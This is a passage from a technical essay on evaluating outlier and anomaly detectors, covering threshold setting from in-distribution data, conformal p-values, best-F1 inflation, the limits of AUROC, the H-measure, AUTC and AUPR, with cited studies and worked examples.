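The same measures are still in use. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026), a paper about finding outlying nodes in graphs, reports AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 on seven datasets. Its main table compares nine methods trained without outliers, including softmax confidence, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and energy, which were all first developed for other kinds of data. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, AUROC ranges from 49.9% for ODIN to 95.6% for the method the paper proposes.

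These reasons support comparing detectors without picking an arbitrary threshold, but they don't show that all false-alarm rates should count equally. Researchers could instead set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate (FPR), say 1%, and compare the TPRs. They need only ID data to set these thresholds, whatever the units of the scores.

### Setting a threshold from ID data

The usual threshold is a high quantile of ID scores. These scores should come from held-out inputs, because detectors often fit their training data unusually well. With a nearest-neighbour score and $k = 1$, for instance, every training image has a distance of zero because its nearest neighbour is itself.

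Methods for choosing a threshold vary. *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for log files, uses the 95th percentile of the scores on normal training data. *DQS* (2025) uses the highest score in a validation set as its unsupervised threshold. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the literature seldom addresses the choice of threshold. It uses misclassified in-distribution images as stand-ins for outliers, on the assumption that the two have similar scores. In most of its tests, detection with this threshold was acceptable but worse than with the best possible threshold.

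A quantile from a finite sample is only an estimate, so the FPR on new inputs may differ from its target. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a method with an exact guarantee on the average FPR. Suppose an engineer has scores for 999 ID inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{999}$ that played no part in building the detector. These are the calibration scores. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

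$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{1000}.$$

(In their paper low scores indicate outliers, so the inequality is reversed.) The p-value is $p = 0.005$ if four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, and $p = 0.031$ if thirty are. An engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% flags every input with $p \le 0.01$, which means at most nine calibration scores are as high as its own.

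Suppose the new input is ID. Then it and the 999 calibration inputs are 1,000 draws from the same source, so if there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only increase $p$, so they never make false alarms more common.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored higher than the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, even though one ordinary input in a thousand scores that high. The 1 also limits how strict the threshold can be when the calibration set is small, since no input can have a p-value of 0.01 or less with fewer than 99 calibration scores.

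The p-value is close to one minus the input's percentile rank among the ID scores. Novello and colleagues point out that it has the same interpretation for every score, which solves the problem of scores having different units. Converting scores to p-values also keeps the inputs in the same order, apart from some new ties, so it hardly affects the AUROC.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the 1,000 scores would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires the score function to be trained independently of both the calibration data and the new input. If a camera's lens gets dirty after calibration, later images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and the FPR could be far above 1%.

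The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one such set, and with an unlucky one the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. For continuous scores and independent inputs, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the FPR at level $\alpha$ with $n$ calibration scores:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

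With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.01$, the FPR follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give an FPR between 0.5% and 1.7%, and nearly half give one above 1%. Novello and colleagues checked the formula at $\alpha = 0.1$ with about 530,000 extra house-number images. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, measured the FPR each set gave on the remaining images, and found a spread very close to the predicted one.

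Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, the guarantee holds at every threshold at once. The adjustment makes the p-values larger, so the detector flags fewer inputs and catches fewer outliers. With 1,000 calibration scores, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

For a batch of inputs, an engineer may care more about the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs stays at or below $\alpha$. This needed proof because the p-values share a calibration set and so aren't independent. The same dependence can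 invalidate Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into a single test of whether the batch contains any outliers. When the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 20.5%.

This guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses. The proof uses only the rank of a new ID input and assumes nothing about the scores of outliers. A detector that outputs random numbers satisfies the guarantee while flagging 1% of ID inputs and 1% of outliers. The density model that rated house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images could flag even fewer outliers. Detectors calibrated in this way all have the same guarantee on their average FPR, so any difference in quality is in the TPR, which can't be measured without outliers. One protocol, the three-dataset OD-test, requires each method to fix its threshold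 before it is tested on the final outliers. Most comparisons instead use the AUROC, without fixing a threshold.

### Choosing the best threshold after the test

Anomaly-detection papers often report a different summary, the F1 score, at whichever threshold makes it highest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

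The best F1 is the highest F1 at any threshold on the test set. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) groups it with threshold-independent measures, but describes it as the upper limit of performance under perfect threshold tuning. Like the AUROC, the best F1 uses the test labels and considers every threshold, but it uses the labels to pick the threshold with the highest score, whereas the AUROC averages over the thresholds.

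In the earlier example with nine inputs, the best threshold is 5, where the detector catches three of the four outliers with one false alarm and has an F1 of 0.75. An engineer without labels couldn't know that 5 is best, and might instead flag only scores above the highest score in a validation set of ID inputs. If that highest score were 6, the F1 would be 0.67. *DQS* makes a similar comparison on its own data and finds that the best threshold, which it calls hypothetical because it requires the test labels, gives a higher F1 in every case.

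*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) defends best F1 as a standard way to compare anomaly scores in time series. It argues that a poor rule for setting the threshold could make a good score look bad, and that using each model's best threshold removes this influence. That is reasonable if the aim is only to compare scores, but it can raise some detectors' F1 more than others', depending on how far each detector's F1 at the threshold it would otherwise have used falls below its best. Best F1 is also easy to misread as the performance a user could expect. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* avoids this by stating that its F1 scores would be unattainable without the labels, which it used to search for the best threshold.

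Best F1 also has no fixed value for a useless detector. Flagging every input gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence of outliers, $\pi$, so the F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.18 when a tenth of the test inputs are outliers and 0.67 when half are. Best accuracy has a similar problem, since a detector can always match the share of the larger class by assigning every input to it.

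Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, measured how much such choices can inflate results. They trained the same model, a one-class support vector machine with default settings, on the normal data from two medical datasets (Arrhythmia and Thyroid) and from Kddcup, a set of network connection records, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In the first version of the test, they held out 20% of the data and set the threshold from the labeled training portion. In the second, they moved the anomalies left over from the training portion into the test set and flagged as many inputs as there were anomalies. The third was the same, except that they held out only 5% of the data, which left far fewer normal inputs in the test set. In the fourth, they chose the threshold with the best F1.

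| Test | F1: Arrhythmia | F1: Kddcup | F1: Thyroid | AUROC: Arrhythmia | AUROC: Kddcup | AUROC: Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% held out | 0.451 | 0.102 | 0.446 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.935 |
| Training anomalies added | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.806 | 0.735 | 0.931 |
| Only 5% held out | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.929 |
| Best-F1 threshold | 0.888 | 0.971 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.929 |

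Choosing the best threshold added between 0.021 and 0.031 to the F1. The gain over a threshold set from ID data alone would probably be larger, because the threshold in the row above already used the number of anomalies in the test set. The changes to the test set affected the F1 much more. On Kddcup, they raised it from 0.102 to 0.940 but changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

The high F1 scores mean little, given the proportions of anomalies that Fourure and colleagues report. In the third version of the Arrhythmia test, about 77% of the inputs were anomalies, so flagging every input would have given an F1 of about 0.87, as good as the trained model's 0.867. The model's AUROC of 0.803 shows that its scores did carry information, which was not apparent from the F1 at that threshold.

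Fourure and colleagues recommend using the AUROC for such comparisons and moving the leftover training anomalies into the test set. Moving them makes F1 misleading but doesn't change the expected AUROC, and the extra anomalies make the AUROC estimate more precise. On Arrhythmia, with 20% of the data held out, the standard deviation of the AUROC across runs fell from 0.065 to 0.020.

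## What does the area leave out once a threshold has to be set?

A detector in use has one threshold, and therefore one TPR and one FPR. A high AUROC limits how bad that pair can be, but only weakly when the FPR is low.

### The worst detector with a given AUROC

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of $A$ and catches a share $t$ of the outliers at an FPR of $a$. The ROC curve never falls, so it is no higher than $t$ to the left of $a$ and no higher than 1 to the right. The area is therefore at most $at + (1 - a)$, and rearranging gives

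$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{a}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero and the AUROC guarantees no detection at all.

| AUROC | Guaranteed TPR at 10% FPR | at 5% FPR | at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees that a detector catches at least 80% of outliers at a 5% FPR, but at a 1% FPR it may catch none. This happens when 1% of the ID inputs, perhaps badly overexposed photographs, score higher than every outlier, and the other 99% score lower than any outlier. Each outlier then scores higher than 99% of the ID inputs, which gives an AUROC of 0.99, but a threshold with a 1% FPR flags only the overexposed photographs.

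If both classes have Gaussian scores with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.99 means a much higher TPR, 95% at a 5% FPR and 83% at a 1% FPR. A stronger guarantee also holds for any ROC curve that never gets steeper from left to right, which is the case when a higher score always means higher odds of being an outlier. For such curves, an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at a 5% FPR and at least 50% at a 1% FPR. The worst case at 1% is a curve that rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.02, 1). We can't assume that a real curve has this property, however. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers quite commonly dip below the diagonal near 0 or 1. A curve that starts below the diagonal has to get steeper later.

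### When two curves cross

The detector with the higher AUROC can be worse at every false-alarm rate an engineer would accept. Suppose a "patchy" detector scores 60% of the outliers above all in-distribution (ID) inputs but can't tell the other 40% from ID inputs at all, while a "steady" detector places every outlier among the top fifth of ID scores, spread evenly over that range.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
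|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 0.80 | 60.4% | 62% | 68% |
| Steady | 0.90 | 5% | 25% | 100% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 13%. Below that rate, the patchy detector catches more outliers, and the steady detector's higher AUROC comes entirely from higher FPRs. Neither curve gets steeper as the FPR rises, so this can happen even when the scores are well-behaved.

ROC curves probably cross often. Hand (2009) points out in *Measuring classifier performance* that researchers mostly compare methods of similar quality, whose curves lie close together, so one curve is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites an earlier comparison of several ordinary classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best throughout.

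### Measures for low false-alarm rates

One remedy is to measure only the part of the curve that matters. The partial area up to an FPR of $a$ is the area under the curve between 0 and $a$. Dividing it by $a$ gives the average TPR over that range:

$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a \text{TPR}(f)\,df.$$

This is also the probability that a random outlier outscores a random ID input whose score is in the top fraction $a$ of ID scores. Hand credits such restricted areas to McClish in 1989 and to Dodd and Pepe in 2003. Up to an FPR of 5%, the average TPR is 61% for the patchy detector and 12.5% for the steady one. With a limit of 20%, the patchy detector still leads, 64% to 50%, but with a limit of 50% it trails, 70% to 80%. Because the limit can change which detector leads, it is better to choose it before seeing the results.

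An engineer who knows the acceptable false-alarm rate can compare detectors' TPRs at that rate. Whether FPR95 also fixes the false-alarm rate depends on which class a paper calls positive.

With ID inputs as positives, FPR95 is the share of outliers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is 38% for the patchy detector and 75% for the steady one. With outliers as positives, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at which the detector catches 95% of outliers, which is 87.5% for the patchy detector and 19% for the steady one. Lower is better under both conventions, so they rank the two detectors in opposite orders.

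Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers count in-distribution (ID) images as positive, some count outliers as positive, and some don't name the positive class. They place the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark in the first group, whereas version 1.5 counts outliers as positive. Only the first convention fixes a low false-alarm rate; the second fixes a high detection rate, which makes sense when a missed outlier is the more serious error.

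Measuring a TPR at a very low FPR requires many ID inputs. With 50, the measured FPR can be 0% or 2% but not 1%. With 100, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the highest-scoring ID input alone. Even zero false alarms on 200 ID inputs is weak evidence that the FPR is below 1%, because a detector with a true FPR of 1% would achieve this 13% of the time. Bringing this probability below 5% takes 299 inputs.

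As with the conformal p-values earlier, a 1% threshold set on about 1,000 ID inputs has a true FPR between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For the Gaussian detector with an AUROC of 0.99, the TPR is 76% at the lower FPR and 88% at the higher one. Adding outliers to the test wouldn't narrow the range, since the uncertainty comes from the ID sample. A small outlier sample also adds error. With 100 outliers and a TPR of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Part of the AUROC's appeal is that it avoids this problem by using all the scores, including those far from any threshold an engineer would choose.

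### Hand's objection and the H-measure

Hand argued, more fundamentally, that the AUROC is incoherent as a measure of classification because it amounts to weighting false positives against false negatives differently for different classifiers.

Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a missed outlier $1 - c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence of outliers. At threshold $\lambda$ the expected cost per input is

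$$L(c, \lambda) = c(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(\lambda) + (1-c)\,\pi\,(1 - \text{TPR}(\lambda)).$$

Suppose inputs with a given score have a probability $q$ of being outliers. Flagging one of them has an expected loss of $c(1-q)$, and letting it pass has an expected loss of $(1-c)q$. Flagging has the lower expected loss if $q > c$. If $q$ rises with the score, the best threshold is the score at which $q = c$.

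Often nobody knows $c$ in advance. One can then average the lowest achievable cost over a range of plausible values, which requires a probability distribution for $c$. Hand showed that the AUROC corresponds to one particular distribution. Pick a random input from the mixture of ID inputs and outliers, and set $c$ equal to the $q$ of its score. The best threshold is then that input's own score, $T$. In the average, the cost of false alarms has the weight $q$, which picks out the outliers among the random inputs, and the cost of misses has the weight $1-q$, which picks out the ID inputs. The average lowest cost is

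$$\pi(1-\pi)\left[\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\text{FPR}(T) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,(1-\text{TPR}(T))\right] = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

because each of the two expectations is the probability that an ID input outscores an outlier.

However, $q$ depends on the detector. With equal numbers of outliers and ID inputs, 30% of all inputs are outliers with $q = 1$ for the patchy detector, and the other 70% of inputs have $q = 2/7$. Its AUROC therefore reflects a 70% chance that a miss is two and a half times as serious as a false alarm, and a 30% chance that a miss doesn't matter. On the same inputs, the steady detector's AUROC reflects a 60% chance that a false alarm is five times as serious as a miss, and a 40% chance that a false alarm doesn't matter. But the seriousness of a missed outlier can't depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in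 inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution $w(c)$ for every classifier:

$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad L = \int_0^1 \min_\lambda L(c,\lambda)\, w(c)\,dc,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the value of $L$ for a classifier that can't separate the classes at all. $H$ is thus the fraction of that cost which the classifier saves. Hand would like researchers to choose $w$ from their knowledge of the problem. As a default he proposed the Beta(2, 2) distribution, $w(c) = 6c(1-c)$, which is highest where the two errors are equally serious and falls to zero at the extremes.

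H and the AUROC can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In one of Hand's examples, two simple models use different variables to predict whether bank customers will turn out good or bad. The first has an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, the second an AUROC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Differences this small on a small dataset could be due to chance, but they show that the two measures are not interchangeable.

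Prevalence complicates the default. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent and both errors are equally serious, approving everything costs very little. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore proposed Beta($1+\pi$, $2-\pi$), whose peak is at $c = \pi$, so that errors on the rarer class typically cost more. (They say it reduces to Beta(2, 2) for classes of equal size, but the formula gives the slightly flatter Beta(1.5, 1.5).)

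The H-measure doesn't automatically favour low false-alarm rates either. With equal numbers of outliers and inliers and the original default setting, H is 0.45 for the patchy detector and 0.70 for the steady one, the same order as their AUROCs. Which detector is better depends on the application. With equal numbers, the patchy detector is better only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. With one outlier in 1,000 inputs, it is better unless a miss is at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

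Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold. They drop this assumption. In their version, the relative weight of the two errors is uniformly distributed, and the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input, whatever the costs. If the weight combines cost with prevalence, the expected loss is

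$$\frac14 + \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}.$$

This method of choosing thresholds is the same for every classifier, so the comparison is coherent. But it assumes very poor choices, since even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4. Flach and colleagues also showed that the H-measure is a variant of the existing area under the cost curve, and they consider its Beta(2, 2) distribution no less arbitrary than a uniform one.

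In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that the AUROC is coherent for screening, where a clinic or bank can investigate only a fixed share of cases and sets the threshold accordingly. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), they call the derivation by Flach and colleagues correct but object to treating every rank as an equally likely threshold. They give the example of a disease that affects one person in two million, for which nobody would want a test that flags 90% of the population. They call the uniform distribution over ranks a strong assumption that people make without realising it, though it might look like a neutral expression of ignorance.

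The charge of incoherence is much weaker for detectors built without outliers. An engineer with no outliers doesn't know $q$ and can't find the threshold that minimises cost, but can use ID data to set a false-alarm rate. The AUROC averages the TPR over false-alarm rates, with the same uniform weights for every detector. Hand recognises this reading but prefers to fix the distribution of costs, because the problem determines the costs, whereas the user chooses the false-alarm rate. Without outliers, however, the user can choose only the false-alarm rate. The weights themselves are still open to objection, because half of the total weight falls on false-alarm rates above 50%.

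The H-measure also has a drawback for such detectors. Hand replaces any dent in an ROC curve with a straight line, which an engineer could achieve by switching at random between the thresholds at the dent's two ends. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) notes that this inflates the measured performance of the underlying classifier. In Hand's example, a dented curve with an AUROC of 0.50 has an H of 0.348, while two curves with AUROCs of 0.75 have lower H values of 0.293 and 0.288. The dented curve may well be the most useful of the three to someone who can see where the dent is, but locating it requires labeled outliers.

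### The gap between the scores

The AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary detectors tested on CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. The second is better on all the standard measures, but the first has a much clearer gap between most of its ID scores and most of its outlier scores, so many thresholds would work about equally well. They argue that the first may be preferable in practice, since a small mistake in the second detector's threshold could cause many errors.

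They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) to measure this. It requires scores between 0 and 1. One plots the FPR and the share of missed outliers, the false-negative rate (FNR), against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac12\left[\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(\lambda)\,d\lambda + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(\lambda)\,d\lambda\right].$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID input a score of 0 and every outlier a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, while one whose scores carry no information about which inputs are outliers has an AUTC of 0.5.

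There is a simpler way to write it. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the FPR curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean outlier score. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar s_{\text{in}} - \bar s_{\text{out}}}{2},$$

where $\bar s_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{out}}$ are the two means. The AUTC measures only the distance between the means and takes no account of how much the two groups of scores overlap.

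The AUTC can be misleading about errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, as outliers. SNGP had the better AUTC, at 26.4% against ODIN's 33.6% (lower is better). At a 5% FPR, however, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers, while ODIN missed only 4.3%. ODIN also had the higher AUROC, at 99.1% against 97.4%.

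A second objection, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, is that the AUTC changes when the scores are rescaled. Suppose a detector gives every ID input 0.47 and every outlier 0.53. Its AUROC is 1 and its AUTC is 0.47, almost as bad as a useless detector's. Replacing each score $s$ with $1/(1+e^{-200(s-0.5)})$ turns these values into about 0.0025 and 0.9975, and the AUTC falls to about 0.0025, although the detector can still make exactly the same decisions. Energies and feature distances don't lie between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a rescaling before computing their AUTC.

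One natural way to scale the scores is to replace each with its percentile rank among the ID scores. The mean ID score is then 0.5 and the mean outlier score is the AUROC, so the AUTC becomes $0.75 - \text{AUROC}/2$. It therefore ranks detectors exactly as the AUROC does, and anything it adds on other scales comes from the choice of scale.

The concern behind the AUTC is still reasonable. A wide gap between inlier and outlier scores protects against errors if it is large compared with how far the scores may shift after the engineer sets the threshold. Stretching the scores with a formula doesn't help, because it stretches the shifts too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether better separation on their measure leads to more robust detection. They also recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold, the same one for all outlier datasets. At its 5% FPR threshold, ODIN missed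 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers but 50.9% of the house numbers. A threshold tailored to the house numbers would have made the FPR and the miss rate both 18.5%, but a detector in use can't have a separate threshold for each source of outliers.

### When all the scores shift

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold fail badly. Suppose ID scores have a mean of 0 and outlier scores a mean of 3.29, and both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.99, and a threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 95%.

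| Change in all scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 5% | 95% |
| Up by 1 | 0.99 | 26% | 99.6% |
| Down by 1 | 0.99 | 0.4% | 74% |

Such a shift can occur without changing the classifier's predictions. If retraining raises every logit by 1, the class probabilities stay the same, but every energy score (with $T = 1$) falls by 1. An engineer who kept the old threshold would miss more outliers, even though the AUROC would not change. A dirty lens or a new camera could also move the scores, though probably not by the same amount for every input.

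The problem also arises when one detector serves several sources at once. Suppose a second camera raises all scores by 3.29, so that its ID images score like the first camera's outliers. The detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on each camera separately. If each camera supplies half of the ID images and half of the outliers, the AUROC on the pooled images is only about 0.87, because an outlier from the first camera scores higher than an ID image from the second only half the time. An engineer therefore can't tell from a separate AUROC for each dataset whether one threshold will work for all of them.

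Hand and Anagnostopoulos consider the AUROC a valid measure of how separable two classes are because it does not depend on the scale, but they distinguish separability from how well a classifier performs with a threshold. If an engineer has fresh ID data from the new conditions, resetting the threshold at the same ID quantile corrects a uniform shift. In the example, this would restore the original 5% and 95%.

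### Rare outliers

Even when the TPR and FPR at a threshold are exactly as promised, most alarms may be false. Precision depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% if half of the inputs are outliers. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, then 100,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs are outliers, a precision of about 1.9%.

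The AUROC is the same in both situations. The Gaussian detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has these rates at a threshold of 1.645. Raising the threshold to 3.29 cuts the FPR to 0.05% and the TPR to 50%. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, half of the alarms are then outliers, but the detector misses half of the outliers. Whether this is acceptable depends on who has to check the alarms, since they would check about 54 inputs for every outlier found at 1.645 and only two at 3.29.

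### The precision-recall area

This example is the usual argument for replacing the AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) when outliers are rare. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that, at a fixed prevalence, each point on an ROC curve with a TPR above zero corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve. It also shows that if one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, so is its precision-recall curve. The two areas can therefore disagree about which detector is better only when the curves cross. The paper also argues that precision-recall curves are more informative when one class is much larger than the other.

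In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot...*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued this more strongly. An ROC plot looks the same however rare the positives are, so a reader may assume from a good curve that the alarms are reliable. A precision-recall plot shows directly what share of the alarms are false.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion that many papers draw from this, that the AUPR is generally the better measure for imbalanced data. They prove that, if $T$ is the score of a random outlier and $S$ the score of a random input from the whole mixture,

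$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(T)], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(T)}{P(S > T)}\right].$$

The denominator is the share of all inputs that the detector flags at threshold $T$. This share is small when the threshold is high, so false alarms among the highest scores lower the AUPR the most, whereas the AUROC weights all false alarms equally.

A second theorem applies this to single mistakes, where a mistake is an outlier ranked just below an ID input. Suppose a detector ranks nine inputs, from highest score to lowest, as outlier, outlier, ID, outlier, ID, outlier, ID, ID, ID. It makes two mistakes, one in third and fourth place and the other in fifth and sixth. Correcting either one raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90. Correcting the higher one raises the AUPR (computed as the average precision at each outlier) from 0.854 to 0.917, but correcting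 the lower one raises it only to 0.888.

The difference between the two measures is therefore in which mistakes they emphasise, and it exists at any prevalence. The patchy and steady detectors show this:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPR, half outliers | AUPR, one outlier in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Steady | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.005 |

The patchy detector already has the higher AUPR when the classes are equal in size. Rarity makes the gap much wider but doesn't cause the reversal.

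McDermott and colleagues also warn that the AUPR can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, they gave two groups prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted a ranking to improve either the AUROC or the AUPR. Adjusting for the AUROC improved the ranking in both groups about equally, while adjusting for the AUPR favoured the group with more positives and, in one version of the experiment, made the ranking within the other group worse. Tests with real models on four standard fairness datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, though the bias tended to grow with the difference between them. None of these experiments involved outlier detection, but the same mechanism might matter if an engineer used the AUPR to choose settings for a detector that serves two factories with different defect rates.

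A search of over 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed the AUPR was better than the AUROC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim. Papers often confuse the precision-recall curve with its area. The curve can be a better way to show how a detector will behave, as Davis and Goadrich argued, but that doesn't make its area a better way to rank detectors.

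McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC when the application is unknown or misses are especially serious, and the AUPR when false alarms are worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. The theorems support the advice about the AUPR better than the advice about the AUROC. When misses are especially serious, mistakes among low-scoring outliers matter most, but the AUROC gives them no extra weight. When the application is unknown, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value correcting one mistake over another. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this uniform weighting a strong assumption, and it is a poor one for a detector that can raise only a few alarms a day.

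The AUPR depends on the prevalence of outliers, which in a benchmark is just their share of the test set. When half the test images are outliers, the patchy and steady detectors look almost equally good, with AUPRs of 0.86 and 0.83, although one is over a hundred times better than the other when one image in 1,000 is an outlier. A reader can't work out that difference from the two AUPRs. If a paper reports the TPR at a stated low FPR, however, the reader can calculate the precision at any prevalence. At a 1% FPR and one outlier in 1,000, the patchy detector's precision would be 5.7% and the steady detector's 0.5%.

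## Can one detector be best against every kind of outlier?

If outliers can appear anywhere among the ID data, no detector has the highest AUROC against all of them. This follows from the fact, shown earlier, that the AUROC is the outliers' average percentile rank among the ID data. If $r_s(x)$ is the percentile rank that a score $s$ gives to an input $x$, then for an outlier distribution $Q$

$$\text{AUROC}(s; Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[r_s(x)].$$

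The score and the ID data determine the ranks, and $Q$ determines only how much weight each rank gets. The AUROC is therefore linear in $Q$. If 30% of the outliers come from one source and 70% from another, the AUROC is 0.3 times the first source's AUROC plus 0.7 times the second's. A detector's average AUROC over several outlier datasets, using the same ID test images each time, is therefore its AUROC against an equal mixture of those datasets.

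### Why two detectors must trade places

Suppose the "outliers" are more ID inputs. Of two random ID inputs, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. For every detector, the average percentile rank of ID inputs is therefore one half, and a detector can rank some ID inputs higher only by ranking others lower.

If two detectors' ranks differ on some share of the ID data, the difference $r_1(x) - r_2(x)$ is positive for some ID inputs and negative for others, because it averages zero over all of them. The first detector has the higher AUROC if all the outliers fall where the difference is positive, and the second does if they all fall where it is negative. Such outliers look like ordinary inputs, as when a broken thermometer keeps reporting a normal temperature.

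For example, suppose the ID data fall into three regions, A, B and C, and each detector gives every input in a region the same score. The first detector ranks the regions A, B, C from least to most anomalous, and the second ranks them B, C, A.

| Region | Share of ID data | Rank from first detector | Rank from second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 30% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
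| C | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The first detector scores every point in B above all of A and equal to the other points in B, so B's rank is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. Both columns of ranks average 0.5 when weighted by the ID shares.

If all the outliers are in C, the first detector has the higher AUROC, 0.90 to 0.40. If they are all in A, the second has the higher AUROC, 0.75 to 0.25. An equal mix of A and C gives both detectors 0.575. The ranks differ by 0.5 in every region, so the first detector does better whenever fewer than half of the outliers are in A. Tajwar and colleagues, among others, have measured such reversals on real images.

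The fixed average also limits the performance a single detector can guarantee. Unless a score ties all ID inputs, it ranks some of them below one half, and outliers concentrated on those inputs produce an AUROC below 0.5. Only a constant score never does worse than chance, and its AUROC is always 0.5. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which outlier distributions matter.

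### Outliers where there are no ID data

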